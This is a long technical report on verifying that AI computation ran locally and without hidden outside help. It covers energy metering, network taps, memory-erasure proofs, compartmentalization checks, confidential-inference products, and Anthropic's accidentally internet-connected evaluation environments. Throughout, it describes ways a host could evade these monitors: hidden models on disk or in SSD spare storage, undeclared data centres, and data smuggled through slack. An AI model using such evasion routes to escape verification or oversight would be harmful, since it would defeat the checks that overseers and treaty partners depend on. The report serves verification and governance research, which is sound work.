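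| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter could miss, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work uses when the inspector repeats it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

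The second row requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, and no available method can establish it if the host is dishonest. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, repeating the declared work hardly helps, and the limit stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might be able to detect the clock speed.

The measurements cover only one type of GPU and come from the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter. In a real data centre, an external meter would also measure the energy used by cooling and power supplies, which would weaken the limit.

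For locality, the larger problem is that the calculation assumes the declared work ran, which a meter can't confirm. If the replies were brought in from outside in a photograph, the host could use all the expected energy on hidden training, and the metered total might still look right.

### Data centres that nobody declared

A tap records only the cable it is attached to. A host with an undisclosed second data centre can copy a customer's prompt before it reaches the gateway, answer it in the second building and send the reply straight to the customer. If the host claims that the reply came from the monitored building, an auditor can ask for the matching hash, which the host won't have, but a customer who never requests an audit wouldn't notice.

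Declared data centres can work together without creating this gap. Each would have its own gateway, and every hash recorded when data left one building would have to match a hash recorded when it entered another. Traffic from an undeclared building would have no matching record at its source, but the host could claim it came from ordinary customers.

A forbidden training run is even harder to detect, because an undeclared data centre can train a model without exchanging anything with the monitored one. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover finding undeclared data centres. The delay checks used to locate AI chips could help, but only with chips an inspector already knows about and can require to respond.

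## What about influence stored inside before the computation began?

Suppose a host declares a small language model but keeps a second one, ten times as large, on the same server's disk. When a customer's prompt arrives, the sealing agent cuts the server off and the larger model writes the answer. No outside signal reaches the server, so a seal, a network tap and a clock would all detect nothing wrong. The answer also counts as local, because the definition allows everything the machine held before the verifier revealed the prompt.

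To exclude this, the verifier has to know what was in the prior state $S$. One part is the *declared state* $D$, the software and weights that the host committed to in advance. The rest is *hidden state* $H$, which might include stored answers, leftovers from earlier requests or a whole undeclared model. Hidden state had no influence if, for every other content $H'$ that the same memory could have held,

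$$F(D, H', x, r, e) = F(D, H, x, r, e).$$

Locality doesn't require this. If the host has declared its program, replaying it from $D$ alone can check the text, apart from the slack. But nobody can replay a workload that the host keeps secret. An inspector may also worry about a hidden model that never writes an official reply and sends its results out through side channels.

### What a fresh question can rule out

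At two bytes per token, a terabyte of storage holds about 1.7 billion replies of 300 tokens each. A host could fill such a table with answers to likely questions. But if the correct answer depends on a number with 20 random digits, the chance that the table contains the right entry is about

$$\frac{1.7 \times 10^{9}}{10^{20}},$$

or one in 60 billion. The random digits have to change the answer, or the host can ignore them and look up the rest.

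A hidden model can still answer a question it hasn't seen before. Even a few lines of code can multiply any two 20-digit numbers, whereas a table of the results would need about $10^{40}$ entries. A fresh question therefore forces the host to compute something, but it doesn't limit which program or model the host uses. To exclude a hidden model, the verifier has to make sure the host had no room to store one.

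### Filling the memory with noise

Perito and Tsudik introduced the *proof of secure erasure* in 2010, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. They were concerned with small sensors that malware might have infected. Finding malware is difficult, so they proposed overwriting everything instead:

1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold.
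2. The device sends the same bits back.
3. The verifier sends a clean copy of the software.
4. The device confirms that it has received the copy.

This works because random data can't be compressed. If the memory holds $n$ bits and the device secretly keeps $b$ bits of old data, it has only $n-b$ bits left for the random string. Its chance of returning the whole string correctly is at most $2^{-b}$. For ten bytes of malware, that is less than one in $10^{24}$.

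Sending everything back is slow over a sensor's radio, so the device can return a short checksum instead. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because the device could calculate it as the data arrived and store almost none of the data. Perito and Tsudik use a checksum that needs a key, and the key is the last part of the random data, so the device can't start the calculation until it has received everything. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28.

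The proof works only if the device gets no outside help during it. Otherwise, the device could send the random data to a nearby laptop, keep its malware, and get the right reply from the laptop. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio to prevent this. According to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), work on memory erasure commonly assumed no outside help.

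### Asking for the data against a clock

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a time limit. Once the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and measures how long each reply takes. A distant accomplice may have a complete copy of the data, but its replies would arrive too late. As in distance bounding, the device does almost no work while being timed, because it only has to look up a block.

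The verifier can send all the random data, or it can send a short *seed* from which the device generates the data. A seed saves a lot of traffic but creates a new way to cheat. If each block were a hash of the seed and the block's number, the host could store only the seed and calculate any block on request.

Bursuc and colleagues prevent this by making the blocks depend on one another. The value of block $n$, called its *label*, is

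$$L(n) = H(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are earlier blocks. A host that has thrown away a label has to recalculate the labels it depends on, and perhaps the ones before those. The pattern of dependencies makes this slow even if the host has kept many other labels. The device can also build the labels in place, overwriting its working data as it goes, so that little memory escapes the wipe. Bursuc and colleagues proved that their method erases all but a small proportion of the memory, whereas the proof for an earlier design covered only one thirty-second of it.

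These protocols were designed for cheap connected devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared several and found them feasible on small devices, though none was best in every setting. But an AI server has millions of times more memory than Perito and Tsudik's sensor.

### The first test on AI hardware

*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports an attempt to apply the seed method to servers. The company first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and then measured the method's speed on a machine with NVIDIA H200 GPUs and on a one-terabyte solid-state drive (SSD).

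Let $q$ be the number of hashes a cheating host can calculate before the time limit, and $\gamma$ the smallest number it needs to restore a missing label. The wipe is secure if

$$q < \gamma.$$

The server's main processor calculated 40.9 million hashes per second. With a limit of one millisecond, $q$ is 40,900. The method requires $\gamma$ to be a power of two, so Amodo Design used 65,536. It used a different hash function for the GPU's memory so that neither the GPU nor the main processor could quickly recalculate the other's labels.

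The server spends most of the time calculating labels that it later discards. Labels near the start of the calculation are easy to restore, so they can't count towards the proof. If the server treated 130 gibibytes of memory (about 140 GB) as one large structure, it would have to calculate 2,084 labels for every one it kept, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many smaller structures, each just large enough to keep $\gamma$ above $q$, greatly reduces the time. The first version of the post left out part of the requirement that labels be hard to restore, and Amodo Design later corrected its figures.

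| What the host wipes | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 with 2 GB of memory | More than 1,900 MB wiped | Measured |
| One-terabyte SSD | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| One tray of an NVIDIA GB200 rack, without SSDs | About 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 server |
| A GB200 system with 15 TB of SSDs | More than 24 hours | Scaled up from the single SSD |

The drive's advertised writing speed was 4,000 megabytes per second, but it sustained this for only about the first 12 gibibytes, because drives of this kind have a small fast area and a much larger slow one. Its average over the whole terabyte was 160 mebibytes (168 MB) per second. Writing to several drives at once might help, but Amodo Design has not tested this yet.

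The wipe leaves some memory uncleared because the program that performs it, the operating system and the drivers all need memory to run. Amodo Design expects to reduce this to less than one gibibyte, but it doesn't yet know how much the GPU drivers will add. At four bits per weight, a gibibyte could hold a model with about two billion weights. It could also hold 1.8 million stored replies, but a fresh question would make those useless. A wipe combined with a fresh question would therefore leave room for a small hidden model but not a large one.

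SSDs leave a bigger gap because they contain spare storage that the server can't normally reach. A host that rewrote the drive's internal software might hide data there. A 2026 estimate based on Amodo Design's figures puts the spare storage at about 110 TB for a full rack, enough for many large models. Keeping SSDs out of the racks would avoid this problem and most of the delay. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design lists wiping it as an open question.

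### Wiping every machine at once

If the verifier wipes two servers, A and B, one after the other, the host can move a hidden model from A to B while A is being tested, and back to A while B is being tested. The host therefore has to simultaneously fill all the machines that could help one another, and keep them filled until the verifier has finished asking questions.

The one-millisecond limit is too long to isolate the machines in a data centre from each other, since light can travel 150 kilometres and back in that time. Cankaya estimates that reading a server's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server over a very fast link takes one to two microseconds. A timer right beside the server might detect the difference. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this, and it could require a separate timer for every server. The alternative is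 to unplug the links between machines during the test.

Asking the questions takes little time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 GB of memory each. A hidden 1 GB model would take up about 0.005% of that memory, so the verifier has to confirm that the host has overwritten more than 99.99% of it. If the host has failed to store one in every 19,200 labels, the verifier needs about 57,500 random questions for a 95% chance of noticing. At one per millisecond, it could ask them in about a minute. The verifier also has to calculate the correct answers from the seed, but it can do so beforehand, and only for the parts of memory it plans to ask about.

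### Putting the declared model back

A wiped server is useless until the host reloads its software and the model's weights. A device on the loading cable can hash the incoming data and compare the result with the host's earlier commitment. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes a fast channel for approved weights and a much slower one, perhaps 100 kilobytes per second, for everything else.

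Perito and Tsudik combined the wipe with the reload. The verifier encrypts the new software and sends it as the random data. Without the key, the device can't distinguish the encrypted software from noise, so it has to store all of it. After the device passes the test, the verifier sends the key and the device decrypts its memory. This would be harder with a secret model, because the verifier, or someone it trusts, would need a copy of the weights.

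Hidden state can build up again after the reload. If undeclared data can enter at $B$ bytes per second and the verifier wipes the machine every $T$ seconds, at most

$$B \times T$$

bytes can accumulate. At 100 kilobytes per second, that is 8.6 GB in a day, 258 MB in 43 minutes and 6 MB in one minute. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* recommends a wipe every few minutes to keep developers from loading parts of a new model. This would be impossible if each wipe took 43 minutes. Even a daily wipe of that length would take the server out of service for 3% of the time, and with SSDs the wipe would last longer than the day. The same source describes memory wipes as possibly impractical, partly because the verifier may not know about all the memory in a server.

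Between wipes, the verifier can also ask for random parts of the declared weights while the server is in normal use. A quick, correct reply shows that the weights are there, but it doesn't rule out other data. The verifier can rule out a large amount of hidden data only if the declared data fill nearly all of the available memory. If a server has 1,000 GB of memory and the host can show that 950 GB hold declared data, at most 50 GB remain for anything hidden.

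A model's weights may be compressible, unlike random data. Perito and Tsudik describe attacks on earlier verification systems in which malware compressed the legitimate program to make room for itself. A working server also constantly changes much of its memory as it processes conversations, and Cankaya says researchers still need a protocol that can check such data without disrupting the service.

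Despite these problems, the approach is attractive because it might work on existing hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed using memory questions or proofs of erasure as a foundation for showing what a data centre is doing.

### Showing that earlier work made no difference

A verifier may not need to erase hidden state if it can show that later answers don't depend on it. Suppose on Monday someone sends a server the solution to a hard problem, disguised as an ordinary request, and the server keeps a copy. On Tuesday the verifier asks about that problem, and the server returns the stored solution. If the host reruns Tuesday's request from the original software and weights, without Monday's copy, the reply will differ.

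*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* uses this kind of independence to distinguish answering prompts from training a leading model. The host first freezes a commitment to its weights and software, which together make up a program $P$. It then divides the recorded traffic into pairs, each with an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$. The workload is *compartmentalized* if, for every pair,

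$$y_i = P(x_i),$$

and the input, the output and the amount of computing all stay below agreed limits. The verifier picks some of the pairs at random, and the host has to reproduce each output from the frozen commitment and the recorded input alone. The verifier doesn't need to read the program or the customers' data, so the host can keep both secret.

The rerun has to start on a clean machine. If the machine still had Monday's copy of the solution, it would reproduce Tuesday's reply and the check would pass. Compartmentalization therefore still requires wiping, but the host may only need to wipe the few machines that perform the checks.

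One published comparison shows why training would exceed the limits. A million tokens of text take up about 2 MB. Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the *training state* left by the one before, which consists of the current weights and the records that the training method uses to adjust them. For Moonshot's model Kimi K3, this state takes up roughly 10 to 20 TB. The state changes after every step, so the frozen commitment can't contain it, and the host would have to supply it as input. At the upper figure, that is

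$$\frac{20 \times 10^{12}}{2 \times 10^{6}} = 10^{7},$$

or ten million times the size of a long prompt. At the lower figure, it is five million times.

The host could avoid sending the state by supplying all the earlier training text and repeating the calculation from the start. But a training run on a trillion tokens uses a million times as much text as the long prompt, and the rerun would also exceed the limit on computing. So evading both limits together is much harder than evading either one alone.

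For locality, the check means that work in one compartment can influence another only through the recorded input or the slack. That leaves little room for training but plenty for finished answers, since two megabytes can hold more than 3,000 replies of 300 tokens. If a solution computed on Monday appears in Tuesday's recorded input, the rerun will match, and only an auditor who reads the input will notice.

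### Doubts about the limits

The factor of ten million depends on how developers train models today. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that developers might divide a model into thousands of small "experts" and train each one separately. A 10 MB expert would be only five times the size of the long prompt. According to the paper, no leading model is known to have been divided so finely, but there is no strong reason why it couldn't be done. Researchers might also learn to compress the updates that machines exchange during training to about the size of the text that produced them.

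Reinforcement learning raises a different problem. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the best ones to improve the model. Making the attempts is the same kind of work as answering prompts, so a developer could do it in the monitored data centre and calculate the updates in a hidden one. The attempts would come from a new model that didn't match the frozen commitment, so the host would have to smuggle them out through slack. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that current methods might leave enough slack for this, since a developer needs to keep only the most useful attempts.

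Ordinary services also carry information from one request to the next. A chatbot may remember a customer's earlier conversations, and servers often save intermediate results to avoid reprocessing a long conversation after each message. The host would have to record such memories as input and recalculate the intermediate results during a check. Limits that allow for this stored information also leave more room for hidden messages.

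Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a version without reruns. This version would divide a data centre into groups of machines, called pods, with just enough memory to run today's largest models, and would send each request to a random pod. The network connection would be slow, so pods would need far more GPUs or time to train a larger model together. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of the largest current ones would take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long. It acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for smaller models and for new training methods, and has not built the system yet.

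Random routing would make stored answers less useful, because the host couldn't send a question to the pod that held its answer. But the proposed connection allows 125 MB per second into each pod, or 450 GB in an hour, which is enough for a hidden model with hundreds of billions of weights.

A frozen commitment can also contain a hidden model from the start. If the host commits to two models and uses the larger one for difficult questions, every rerun will match the original output. The verifier can rule this out only by checking which models the commitment contains, either by inspecting the weights in a secure room or by comparing their hash with that of an approved model.

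## Which AI services can give such a guarantee now?

As of December 2026, customers can buy AI services that prove which software handled a prompt, but none appears to certify that no outside computation influenced the output.

### Four uses

| Who wants assurance | Question | Claim needed |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | Did the model I paid for write this? | Correctness |
| An evaluator | Did the model get this score without help? | Locality, plus evidence of which model ran |
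| A regulator | Did this output come from that chip or region? | Locality, plus the machine's location |
| Two rival states | Does this data centre do only permitted work? | Correctness of sampled outputs, a boundary around the building, and limits on other work |

A customer who suspects that another company's model wrote a reply only needs to know that the advertised weights produce that text. A rerun or a proof of correct computation is enough to show this, wherever the work happened. A law firm might still object if its prompt left the provider's building, but its concern would be confidentiality rather than which model wrote the reply.

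Proofs may become practical for this purpose sooner than experts expected. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and put zero-knowledge proofs among those needing roughly five to ten more years of research. Two months later, Anthropic released FlashProve, which costs less than 100 times as much as ordinary inference.

Evaluators have a harder problem because modern tests often let a model use tools for hours, and a rerun would match even if one of the tools had returned the solution. At present, they mostly have to rely on the company's assurance that this didn't happen, because none of the large providers' evaluation services signs its results, according to Ansari.

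*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a better arrangement, in which an AI company puts its weights into an enclave, an auditor puts in the test, and both check the attestation before the test runs. The auditor gets only the agreed results. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried this on eight GPUs with GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues examined could protect only one GPU at a time.

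The protection slowed ordinary text generation by about 7%, or about 33% when the auditor also recorded the model's activations. Recording adds to the slowdown because the main processor has to send each operation to the GPU separately over an encrypted link. Normally, it sends one instruction per token, and the GPU replays a stored sequence of operations.

The enclave doesn't need a network connection during the test because it contains both the model and the test. Pour Demain's design controls what leaves the enclave, to protect the weights. Proving locality would also require blocking what enters, and both sides could verify that block by reading the agreed code.

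A signed record can connect a score to the material the model saw. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes such a record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An enclave signs a record containing hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text given to the model, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the output. The cleaning happens outside the enclave, where the agency could change the text, but an auditor with the original file can repeat the cleaning and compare the hashes. The record doesn't rule out other inputs, and Bicakci doesn't claim it makes the score fair.

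A regulator might want to know that an answer about a European patient came from a computer in Europe. According to *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI offers eligible customers processing on GPUs in the United States or Europe. Anthropic has a setting that keeps inference in the United States. Both are promises about how the companies route requests. According to Ansari, the providers' logs show where a request entered and where the service sent it, but not which hardware ran it.

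A sealed session on one machine with a verified location would be enough for the regulator. If no outside signal reached a server in Frankfurt, then no signal from outside Europe reached it either. However, the session would show only that the answer used at most that machine.

Two states with an agreement to limit AI would learn little about the rest of the building from a certificate for one answer. They would need the gateways, guards and reruns described earlier. Ansari found none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

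### What companies offer

Most services on sale promise confidentiality. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple, Google and Meta already run services designed to keep the operator from reading users' data. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. *OpenPcc* (2026) says that Google's version is hard to verify because its code is closed and outsiders have no copy of the program to inspect.

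OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service keeps prompts and responses encrypted while isolated, attested hardware processes them. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, launch date or price.

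Anthropic has not so far released a comparable service, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and risks for running models in enclaves. Anthropic's newer product for businesses, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), offers a way to detect misuse while keeping the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep prompts or responses after processing them. Such promises limit what happens to data afterwards, and a model could get outside help without breaking them.

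Cloud companies sell more of the components. Google Cloud has a software kit that lets a customer's program check a server's attestation before sending it encrypted prompts. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure runs a language model in a confidential virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, software and standing instructions. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, offers attestation and plans to extend memory protection to the links between GPUs.

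The Canadian developer Cohere launched an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that the model runs in a confidential virtual machine and that a separate Intel service checks the evidence. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so that auditors can confirm the software doesn't log or export data.

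Smaller hosts, such as Phala, NEAR AI and Tinfoil, have made attestation their main selling point. Some publish their source code, and public logs keep the certificates so anyone can later check what ran on a given day. These hosts are still a tiny part of the market. Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that hosts using TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, which distributes requests among providers.

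| Service | Status in late 2026 | Can the workload still reach the network? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Private Inference | Trial with a few customers | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Published design | Ordinary Claude services can use web search and tools |
| Apple, Google and Meta private clouds | In use | No public guarantee of a seal; outsiders can't check Google's closed code |
| Google Cloud's encryption kit | Available | Depends on the server software the customer installs |
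| Azure confidential inferencing | Available | Depends on the approved software |
| Cohere Model Vault | On sale | Depends on serving software that Cohere plans to publish |
| CoreWeave | Attestation available, wider protection planned | Yes, if the customer runs agents that call other systems |
| Phala and NEAR AI | On sale | Depends on code that volunteers can inspect |
| Tinfoil | On sale | The ordinary service supports tools; the audit design restricts exports |

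Many of these answers depend on the software because a confidential virtual machine doesn't restrict network access by itself. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the designers of confidential virtual machines wanted them to work like any other virtual machine, so that developers could move existing programs into them. Those programs can keep their network connections.

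Volunteers audit the smaller hosts by comparing the attestation with the public code and searching for settings that would let the host change what the machine runs, or what it can reach, without changing the evidence. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, from 2025. Volunteers have missed serious flaws, including one that several of them had looked at. One researcher reported that an intermediary in one service could insert its own text into a customer's conversation, which would be outside influence even if the enclave worked perfectly.

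A host also has to switch the protection on. Miller describes one server running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE.

### Has anything changed since the September survey?

Ansari's survey, dated 10 September 2026, says that Anthropic and OpenAI "do not document confidential inference", which seems to conflict with some of these announcements. The survey was about products, and Anthropic's paper, published more than a year before the survey, describes a design that customers couldn't use. The survey also relied on copies of the companies' documentation from 22 May 2026, six months before OpenAI's trial began.

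The survey's scope explains the other differences. It covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. Ansari left out Azure's OpenAI service because it is largely OpenAI's product with Microsoft's controls added, and did not survey the smaller hosts. The survey found that none of the four services let customers request attested inference through the ordinary API, though Google and Amazon sold suitable enclaves separately.

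The main finding therefore still holds for most customers of the largest providers. Ansari concluded that the technology already existed and that the obstacle was the companies' product decisions. He expected that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. OpenAI's trial makes that estimate more believable, but requiring attestation alone would not prove locality.

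### Why an ordinary service is not local

Even the smallest boundary around a large model usually encloses several linked GPUs, and the provider may choose among many such groups. Amazon's Bedrock can send a request to a different region from the one that received it, which helps when one region is busy.

Saved intermediate results can also cross the boundary. OpenAI normally keeps them for five to ten minutes after their last use and at most an hour, though longer on newer models. If a server fetches them from another machine after it receives the prompt, they should match what the server would have calculated, apart from rounding, but the customer can't check this. The provider could put the storage inside the boundary or recalculate everything for certified requests, which would cost more.

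Many services have an easily overlooked safety filter, a separate model that inspects each answer and can block or change it. If the filter runs outside the boundary, it has one bit of influence when it can only block or pass an answer, and much more when it can rewrite the text. Some services also show a model-written summary in place of the reasoning, so the boundary has to include the computer that writes the summary.

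Web search deliberately brings in outside information. All four providers in Ansari's survey offer some form of search or document retrieval with citations, but the model writes the citations, and they have no cryptographic link to the retrieved pages. A reader who follows a citation may find a page that has changed or that the model never received.

An agent can also pass part of a task to another model. OpenAI's software for building agents lets one agent hand a conversation over to another or call it as a tool. Technically, this can look the same as the secret forwarding that Anthropic accused Moonshot of, except that the developer has declared it. A certificate for such a service has to list the models the agent may call, so that declared calls can be distinguished from secret forwarding.

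### Following one agent's request

Suppose a company asks an agent, "What will it cost to ship 40 crates from Rotterdam to Oslo on Tuesday?" The agent needs four pieces of outside help. The sizes in this example are invented.

| Step | Who does the work | Data returned |
|---|---|---|
| Find the customs rules | A search service | 40,000 bytes |
| Get a price | The shipping company | 200 bytes |
| Translate a Norwegian notice | A second model in another building | 2,000 bytes |
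| Add up the costs | A program on a third server | 100 bytes |

If the boundary surrounds only the main model's server, all four replies come from outside it, so the answer isn't local. The provider can either move the boundary or record what crosses it.

The provider could widen the boundary to include the second model and the calculating program, then attest all three servers and seal them off together. It would replace the live search with a copy of the customs rules saved before the question arrived. The shipping company could supply a price list that morning, which would also become part of the prior state. The final answer would then be local, but the price might be out of date. The seal would also have to cover the connections between buildings, where the host has more opportunities to interfere.

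**Signed records.** The provider could instead leave the outside services where they are and have each one sign its reply. The signature would cover the request, the reply, the time, the session's nonce and a counter that goes up by one with each call. The sealing agent would accept only replies signed this way. An auditor could then rerun the main model on the original question and the four replies.

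This would not prove locality, but apart from the slack, any outside influence on the answer would have to be in those 42,300 bytes. Some of the replies can't carry much. If the price has to be a whole number of euros from 0 to 9,999, it can carry at most

$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3 \text{ bits}.$$

The customs page has room for 20,000 tokens at two bytes per token, enough to hold a finished answer many times over. An auditor would have to read it, and even a genuine signature would show only who sent the page, not who wrote it.

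Numbering the calls also exposes omitted results, because they leave gaps in the sequence. Without numbering, the agent could run the search 16 times and record only one result, which would let the host add up to four bits of outside information by choosing which one to keep.

Existing signatures don't provide this guarantee. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning, and Google signs Gemini's reasoning and tool requests, so that they can detect changes when a customer sends the material back in a later message. Ansari notes that outsiders can't use these signatures to verify where the material came from. Because the provider creates the signatures, they would also be weak evidence if the provider itself were suspected of cheating. A signature from the shipping company would be better evidence, but the company would have to agree to sign its prices for strangers to check.

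The signed records are better for a shipping quote because the customer wants a current price. An evaluator testing whether a model can solve a problem unaided would want the wider boundary and no live search.

### When an isolated test is online

The evaluator also needs to know that the boundary is closed. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that some test environments had been connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that ran the environments, had noticed. Anthropic thinks checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

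In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that its first review had missed another set of connected runs, which it found in August while preparing records for the evaluation group METR. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged records. It found no further cases as serious as the first four.

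Nobody involved was trying to fake a result. An evaluator who relied on the written description of these tests could have certified in good faith that they were offline, and been wrong. Attestation might not have revealed the mistake either, because the attested machine's measurements stay the same if the open route is in a router or firewall outside it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company also found configuration errors in its own test environments, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model itself look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment.

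To prove locality, the evaluator would have to keep measuring during the test, because someone could change a setting after the check. A program inside could try to contact outside addresses. A single success would show that the boundary was open, but failures would be much weaker evidence that it was closed, since the program might have tried the wrong addresses. A tap on the cable would be stronger evidence, because it would also record traffic from connections nobody thought to test.

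Anthropic's new rules still allow the test environment one outside connection, to the interface it uses to reach the model. This is sensible for containing an agent, but it leaves the model itself outside the closed environment, on its provider's servers. To certify that a score involved no outside help, an evaluator would have to include those servers in the boundary or persuade the provider to put the model's weights inside the test environment, as in Pour Demain's design.
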